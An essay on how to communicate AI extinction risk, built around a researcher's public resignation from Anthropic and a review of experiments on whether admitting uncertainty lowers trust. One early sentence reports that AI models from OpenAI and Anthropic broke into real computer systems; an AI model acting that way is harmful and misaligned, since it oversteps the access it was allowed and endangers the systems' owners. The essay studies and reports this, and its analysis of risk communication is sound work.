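On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also described the second form of the dilemma as an insider. He said that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

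The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Five days later, paddo (2026) put the figure at 169 million in *I Agree With Jacob*. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. By one count, 22 governors and members of Congress, three of them Republicans, responded by calling for regulation.

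Several colleagues supported Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building.

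Timing contributed to the apparent success of this blunt message. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed only weeks earlier that their models had broken into real computer systems, so many people were ready to listen. The number of views also doesn't measure how many readers changed their minds.

The hostile reaction focused on Coxon himself. A commentary in The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, called the episode "an op" by Anthropic to frighten the public into supporting regulation that would hurt its competitors. It stressed that Coxon had been at the company for only a few months, and that staff of several campaign groups had promoted his posts within minutes. An investor in Anthropic had helped fund these groups.

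The theory fits the facts badly. Coxon accused Anthropic by name and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, which would have hurt Anthropic as much as anyone. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that he also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, though.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, made a more careful criticism. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he accepted that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and that his technical ability was real. But he argued that Coxon had belonged to a network of people worried about AI before he took either job, and that this network had carefully planned the publicity. Most campaigns involve some planning, and that does not make their warnings false. Coxon's earlier beliefs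 matter more, because if he was already afraid when he joined, his resignation is weaker evidence that what he saw inside the companies was frightening.

The Daily Wire's best objection was that Coxon never explained how AI could go from hacking a website to destroying humanity. Coxon needed an argument to answer this, and more caveats would not have helped. The commentator distrusted Coxon but still concluded that the government should take the risk seriously.

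Amodei's reply to Coxon resembles one of Soares's examples of courageous speech, in which a person says that nobody should be racing to build superintelligence, but that he is doing so because he expects to do it better than the next developer. Such a person is at least candid, though Soares thought the racing itself perhaps a bit cowardly. A company that keeps building despite its warnings still gives doubters a reason to think its leaders cannot be as afraid as they say.

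### Schneider's remedies applied to Coxon's warning

Schneider recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. "Gambling with our lives" does this fairly well, because a gambler may win. The loaded dice metaphor was more informative because it showed people the odds and why one hot summer proved nothing. It also suited the climate because every summer is another throw, so people can eventually see that something has changed. Extinction can happen only once, so the gambling image can teach people about the odds but not about how they would learn them. Coxon's other comparison was worse. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI development does not look very different from "Terminator". That image is easy to understand, but it conveys no uncertainty and makes it easy to dismiss the speaker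 as someone overly influenced by films.

Schneider's second remedy, backing short statements with longer work, has become easier because a post can link to a book, which a television spot in 1988 could not do. Coxon's interview with Mills shows why the longer work matters. He had written in his posts that neither company was acting responsibly, but he told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, and that he feared it would cut corners later. The two statements are compatible if the race itself is the irresponsible part, but most people who read the posts would not have guessed the second, and few will have read the interview. A longer text is also the natural place for the explanation The Daily Wire demanded of how AI could kill people.

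Schneider wanted scientists to label subjective probabilities as subjective. Coxon gave no probability, but Hubinger gave one and labeled it as his own in a reply of a few sentences. He wrote that he "personally" put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, considered the risk from present models low, and was worried about future superintelligence. He also referred readers to Anthropic's longer risk report. AI researchers can therefore follow Schneider's advice even in a very short message, but the details are as easily lost as they were in 1988. In paddo's summary, the estimate became over 10 percent "this decade", which cuts the period from ten years to about four.

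Schneider's separation of the danger from the question of what to do also applies to AI risk. Amodei could largely agree with Coxon's warning and still keep building, so accepting the warning doesn't commit a listener to a ban. But the separation is less clean than in Schneider's case, because Coxon and Amodei may disagree over values (how much risk is tolerable) or over fact (whether one company's restraint would only let a more reckless one win).

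A speaker who shares Hubinger's estimate could say most of this in one statement: "I think there is more than a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Nobody can calculate this, so it is my own judgement. I am not worried about today's models. I would give up a lot to avoid that risk, and you may not." This takes about twenty seconds to say at an ordinary pace, which is as long as Schneider had on national television.

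## Experiments on admitting uncertainty and on AI warnings

Schneider assumed that caveats make a warning less effective, and John's defence of well-leading depends on candour sometimes backfiring. Psychologists and communication researchers have tested this assumption many times, usually by writing two versions of a short text about a scientific finding, one of which admits some uncertainty. They show each version to a random half of the participants, then ask them how much they trust the finding and whoever reported it.

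### What the reviews found

On average, admitting uncertainty does not seem to reduce trust in a speaker. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 experiments and found no overall effect, and 23 of the 28 found no effect individually.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), 18 of the 28 control texts, which were supposed to sound certain, contained hedges such as "about" or "maybe". Those experiments compared some hedging with more hedging, which makes an effect harder to detect. In nine experiments, the two versions also differed in complexity or in unrelated details. Dries and colleagues also found no effect in the seven experiments without major flaws, but so few experiments can easily miss a small effect. Nearly all the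 experiments also used invented texts, so participants were judging a source with no reputation to lose.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) examined each type separately, because an average of zero can hide effects in opposite directions. It covered 43 articles, with 71 experiments and nearly 63,000 people. Admitting a gap in knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09). Reporting a disagreement among experts (consensus uncertainty) or giving a range (technical uncertainty) had no clear effect on credibility, but both made people slightly less favourable towards whatever the message supported (*d* = −0.12 for disagreement and −0.15 for a range).

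The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, then *d* = 0.09 is a difference of about a seventh of a point. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader of the hedged text would give the higher rating half the time with no effect, between 52 and 53 percent of the time with *d* = 0.09, and about 46 percent of the time with *d* = −0.15. Effects this small are impossible to notice in a conversation, but they might matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people.

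Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, had earlier looked at 68 experiments with almost 39,000 people. They did not average the effects, but recorded whether each one was significantly positive, significantly negative or neither. The two reviews compare as follows, with asterisks on averages that were not statistically significant:

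| Kind of uncertainty | Guo and colleagues: credibility | Guo and colleagues: attitudes | Gustafson and Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (gaps in knowledge) | +0.09 | −0.05* | Mixed |
| Consensus (experts disagree) | −0.08* | −0.12 | Negative or no effect |
| Technical (ranges and probabilities) | −0.06* | −0.15 | Positive or no effect |

The reviews agree that telling people that experts disagree does not help a speaker. Gustafson and Rice list 17 publications in which it had a negative effect. In several of these, however, the main effect was a drop in people's own certainty or in how certain they thought scientists were. People should feel less certain when they learn that experts disagree, so such a drop may show only that they understood what they read.

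*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes an experiment in which people trusted the medical profession more when outside researchers pointed out a study's limits than when the study's own scientists did.

Researchers disagree about AI catastrophe, so an honest speaker may have to accept this small drawback. Giving the experts' estimates as a range might reduce it, as long as the range includes estimates from those who think the danger is negligible.

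The reviews disagree about the effect of numerical uncertainty. The negative average effect on attitudes that Guo and colleagues found comes from only three experiments. Gustafson and Rice state that numerical uncertainty never had a negative effect, but their own table contains one. In 1995 experiments on chemical hazards, Johnson and Slovic found that giving a range made a government agency seem more trustworthy but less expert. This probably explains part of the confusion in the literature, because the same sentence can produce opposite results depending on whether researchers measure perceived honesty or perceived competence.

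Both reviews mainly measure persuasion. Gustafson and Rice deliberately left out experiments that tested whether people had understood a message correctly. Their results can therefore show that a caveat made people less convinced, but not whether people had been too convinced before, which matters at least as much to someone who wants to be honest as well as effective.

### Ranges and vague words

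The clearest evidence on uncertainty about numbers comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

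On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 without a caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Trust in the people who wrote the report was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19. Across four online experiments with 4,249 people, the range lowered trust in the figure only slightly (*d* = −0.15) and had practically no effect on trust in the source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the figure much more (*d* = −0.55) and somewhat lowered trust in the source (*d* = −0.21).

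They then ran a test with a real article on the BBC News website, which addresses the complaint about invented texts. In October 2019, one version of the article said unemployment had risen to 3.9 percent, another added only the word "estimated", and a third said "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Of the 1,531 readers who answered a short survey, those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the others did. These readers had chosen the BBC and already thought well of its sources, so a less trusting audience might have reacted differently.

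*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result for COVID-19 statistics, from a survey of 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* adds that the participants came from 12 countries and that saying only that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both the number and the source.

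The vague sentence also gave people less information than the range, so the result doesn't show that they prefer numbers to words. A reader who learns that a figure may be wrong, but not by how much, has good reason to trust it less. A precise caveat in words, such as "the true figure is almost certainly within 5 percent of this", might work as well as a range.

Van der Bles and colleagues also found that adding only "estimated" or "around" did not make people think a number was any less certain, so a speaker who relies on such words conveys little uncertainty. Doubling or halving the width of the range also made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. If the same is true of AI, many listeners may not see much difference between a risk of "5 to 15 percent" and one of "1 to 50 percent" unless the speaker explains it.

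Giving a number can also lose its advantage when the message admits ignorance. Gustafson and Rice summarise a 2019 experiment by Howe and colleagues, in which 1,174 people read climate forecasts. Expressing the uncertainty in numbers increased both trust and acceptance of the message. When the message also admitted gaps in knowledge, there was no significant effect. An AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction above one in ten and adds that nobody can calculate it is also combining a number with an admission of ignorance. On this evidence, the admission would cancel the benefit of giving a number, but would not leave the researcher worse off than if they had not hedged.

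The extra trust gained by giving a number is suspect, because any probability of an AI catastrophe is largely subjective. If listeners trust any number more than an honest "I don't know", the advice to quantify rewards people who invent numbers.

### Caveats in warnings of danger

Unemployment figures are not warnings, and many of the other experiments concern reassuring claims, such as that a vaccine is safe. Doubt does not necessarily weaken a warning the way it weakens a reassurance.

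Gustafson and Rice's table includes a few experiments on actual warnings. Nakayachi and colleagues gave 750 people an estimate of earthquake risk, and those who also read about the estimate's limits trusted the scientists more. In Markon and Lemyre's study of 434 people, participants were more willing to act on a risk from tap water when they were told about gaps in knowledge. Messages that reported a disagreement lowered trust in the source. These results support the idea that uncertainty can be a reason to act, and that disagreement is the more damaging form of uncertainty.

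But in a larger experiment in 2018, Han and colleagues tested messages about vaccines on 2,701 people and found that admitting uncertainty lowered both their trust and their sense of risk. The effect was stronger among people with high literacy, so it was probably not a simple misunderstanding.

Admitting doubt about a remedy seems to have a more clearly negative effect. *Navigating doubt*, a 2026 experiment on a new medicine, found that people who read about uncertainty thought the medicine less effective and were less willing to take it, regardless of where the uncertainty came from. An AI risk communicator who is unsure whether a pause would help should therefore expect that saying so will reduce support for a pause. People ought to respond this way, and their response is a good reason to keep doubts about the remedy separate from doubts about the danger.

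### Friendly and hostile audiences

The effect of a caveat may depend on whether the claim fits what people already believe. Two preregistered experiments in 2025, one with 600 people on COVID-19 vaccines and one with 1,001 people on extreme weather, first asked participants what they believed. Each person then read evidence that fitted or contradicted those beliefs, with or without a statement of uncertainty. The more the evidence contradicted people's beliefs, the more the caveat raised their trust in both the information and its source. When the evidence fitted their beliefs, the caveat lowered that trust. This held for people on both sides of each issue.

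The result is plausible because opponents can take a caveat as a sign that the speaker is not a fanatic and that they themselves may be partly right, while supporters hear their own side backing down. It could also explain why so many experiments find no average effect, since gains among opponents would cancel losses among supporters.

Van der Bles and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their experiment on migration statistics, people with favourable and unfavourable views of immigration reacted to uncertainty in the same way. But everyone read about the same figure, which was the lowest in years and still meant the population was growing. Either side could have found it welcome or unwelcome, so the experiment could not test whether the evidence agreed with their beliefs.

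Climate research offers some support for the newer result. In experiments that Gustafson and Rice include, Joslyn and Demnitz found that numerical uncertainty about climate change improved trust more among Republicans than among Democrats. Disagreement between experts is less helpful with hostile audiences. When Nan and Daily showed people a scientific dispute about vaccine safety, supporters of vaccines became more favourable towards them and opponents became less favourable.

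In an experiment with 214 students, Rabinovich and Morton found that those who saw science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty about climate change than those who thought it uncovers absolute truths. This is the best experimental support for John's worry about people with a false picture of science. In *Too sure or not sure enough?*, Strydhorst and Landrum (2026) suggest that with knowledgeable audiences, trust may depend on how well the scientists' uncertainty matches what the audience will tolerate.

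For AI risk communicators, this implies that hedging weakens their message most at a rally and least in front of sceptical officials. But speakers get most of their applause from people who already agree with them, so they may learn to drop caveats that would have helped them with other audiences.

### When the finding changes

Most of these experiments end within minutes, before a speaker can turn out to be wrong. A few have added a second stage. In *When evidence changes* (2024), Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read an invented statement from a health authority saying that a new COVID-19 vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), an interview with Dries, describes the versions. One expressed no uncertainty, another mentioned uncertainty without explaining it, and the rest explained it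 by either the small number of people who had received the vaccine or the difficulty of tracking what happened to patients.

Participants then learned that new evidence had shown the statement was wrong. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start, and explaining the uncertainty did not appear to do harm. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports a similar result from Batteux and colleagues. When a vaccine turned out to be less effective than a government representative had stated, trust generally fell, but less among people who had first read a message that expressed uncertainty.

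These experiments support Schneider's fear about a cold summer in 1989, but are an imperfect guide to warnings about AI. The health authority had wrongly said there was no danger, while a failed warning of AI catastrophe would be a false alarm. People may forgive a false alarm more easily because nobody has died, or less easily if they gave up something valuable. The participants had also read the caveat only shortly before, whereas a television viewer would have to remember it for years.

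### Whether hedged messages get heard

Schneider also worried about being heard at all. An experiment cannot test that if its participants have agreed to read the whole text, so researchers need to study what people do when they are free to ignore a message.

Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, came closer. They used about 2.16 million tweets from 2017 to 2023 that contained phrases such as "study shows" or "new paper" to test whether uncertainty reduces sharing. A language model scored how uncertain each tweet sounded. Among tweets by the same user, a tweet that was one standard deviation more uncertain got about 4 percent fewer retweets. Users whose tweets were generally one standard deviation more uncertain than other users' got about 10 percent fewer.

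The 4 percent drop in retweets is the better guide to the effect of hedging, because it compares tweets by the same person. The estimate falls to 2 percent without adjustments for things such as the tweet's length and emotional tone. The scoring was also rough, which tends to make a real effect look smaller. And people may tweet more hesitantly about weak or dull findings, in which case hedging does not explain the whole drop.

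To test for a causal effect, Stavrova and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten tweets in two versions, one certain and one uncertain, and showed them to 292 people. Participants were less willing to share the uncertain versions (*d* = 0.22) and trusted them less (*d* = 0.39).

One of the original tweets said that a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of amino acids. The certain version said that a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that the probiotic "significantly enhances" absorption, and the uncertain version said that the study suggests it "might potentially" do so. The experiment compared an exaggeration with a fairly weak hedge, and no participant saw the original wording. It shows that exaggeration has an advantage, which supports Schneider's complaint about the media. It does not show how a statement with a single clear caveat would compare with a plain statement without one.

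So hedging seems to reduce a message's reach, although in the tweets the loss was small compared with other influences. Tweets from accounts with one standard deviation more followers, for example, had 66 percent more retweets, so who gives a warning probably matters much more than whether it is hedged.

The tweets also leave out the editors and journalists who decide what gets covered. In 1988 an editor decided whether a scientist got on television, and may have invited whoever gave the most dramatic answer. Gustafson and Rice mention research showing that press releases with caveats lead to news stories with more caveats, so journalists do not cut them all. But we cannot tell from this how many journalists read a cautious press release and chose another story.

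### Experiments on warnings about AI

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest.

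This method forces people to choose, so they can't rate everything highly. But it yields only a ranking, and one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. The ranking also depends on a small number of messages. One odd message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for the mental health theme, and three weak messages could have done the same to existential risk. According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in its results the theme came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. It is also easier for people to say that a message would move them to act than to act on it. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them with politics.

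The researchers have a stake in the answer. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, and a third works for the communications agency Blue State. They consider extinction a real danger and recommend campaigning on jobs and children as an indirect way to get laws that would also reduce the risk of extinction. They grant that this might produce only superficial measures, such as age limits for chatbots. Their survey is useful evidence about which dangers to emphasise, but it does not compare hedged and unhedged warnings.

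Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common objection that talking about extinction draws attention away from present problems. In three online experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read different accounts of the risks of AI. Those who read about catastrophe remained just as concerned about present problems such as bias and misinformation, and participants consistently considered these problems more pressing than catastrophe. The University of Zurich, where both work, quotes Gilardi as saying that public debate should not be "either-or".

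This counts against Kayser-Bril's suspicion that talk of extinction makes present harms look small, at least for ordinary readers. It cannot show whether such talk takes up the time of legislators, who can pass only so many laws. Hoes had no obvious wish to defend people who warn of extinction, and called their concern "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects strongly to that phrase, but points out that any bias it reveals would have worked against her finding.

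The third study measured the effect of a blunt warning on a live audience. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then took questions and spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

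The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, though two people are too few to draw a conclusion from.

This is more systematic than Soares's evidence from dinners and book endorsements, but it has similar weaknesses. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and about half of the roughly 180 people there are missing from the comparison. No control group heard a different talk, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. The speaker and the host also analysed the results, though they disclose most of these problems.

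The survey shows that a blunt message didn't drive this audience away, but not that a more hedged talk would have persuaded fewer people. People also became more confident in their estimates, especially newcomers, whose confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It may equally be a sign of overconfidence, since an hour is a short time in which to become much surer about the odds of human extinction.

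A survey by the research group AI Impacts suggests that the effect on a more ordinary audience would be smaller. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, about 570 people read arguments for AI risk. When people read only these arguments, their average estimate of the danger rose by 1.3 percent. When they also read counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. The answers also varied with whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so a shift of a few points in any such survey is weak evidence of a change in opinion.

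### The missing experiment

No experiment has yet given people the same warning of AI catastrophe with different amounts of doubt. The evidence that caveats reduce trust only slightly comes from studies of vaccines, unemployment and the climate, and the AI studies either compared subjects or measured one speaker's audience.

Such an experiment could use five versions of a short video by a researcher who believes that AI is likely to kill everyone unless companies stop. The first would state this flatly. The second would give the researcher's probability, and the third would add that this number is a personal judgement which nobody can calculate. The fourth would mention that other experts disagree. The fifth would present ignorance as the reason for alarm, by saying that companies are building something they do not know how to control. All five should be equally long and clear, and the first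 must contain no accidental hedges. The researcher should be willing to defend every version as true, or the experiment would spread falsehoods.

The experiment would need many more people than the Harvard survey. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.1 between two versions, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 8,000 across all five groups.

The choice of what to measure matters even more. Participants should be free to stop watching, so that the experiment records whether the caveats lose their attention. They should also have a chance to take a real action, such as writing to a representative. Researchers should then ask them how likely the speaker thinks a catastrophe is and how many other experts agree, because a version that holds everyone's attention but leaves them with the wrong answers would be effective without being honest.

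A second survey a year or two later could ask what people remember, and whether they still trust the speaker if nothing terrible has happened. A research group could also send journalists either a hedged or an unhedged press release about the same finding, chosen at random, and count how many cover each version. This would be the most direct test of what Schneider told *Discover* about getting media coverage.
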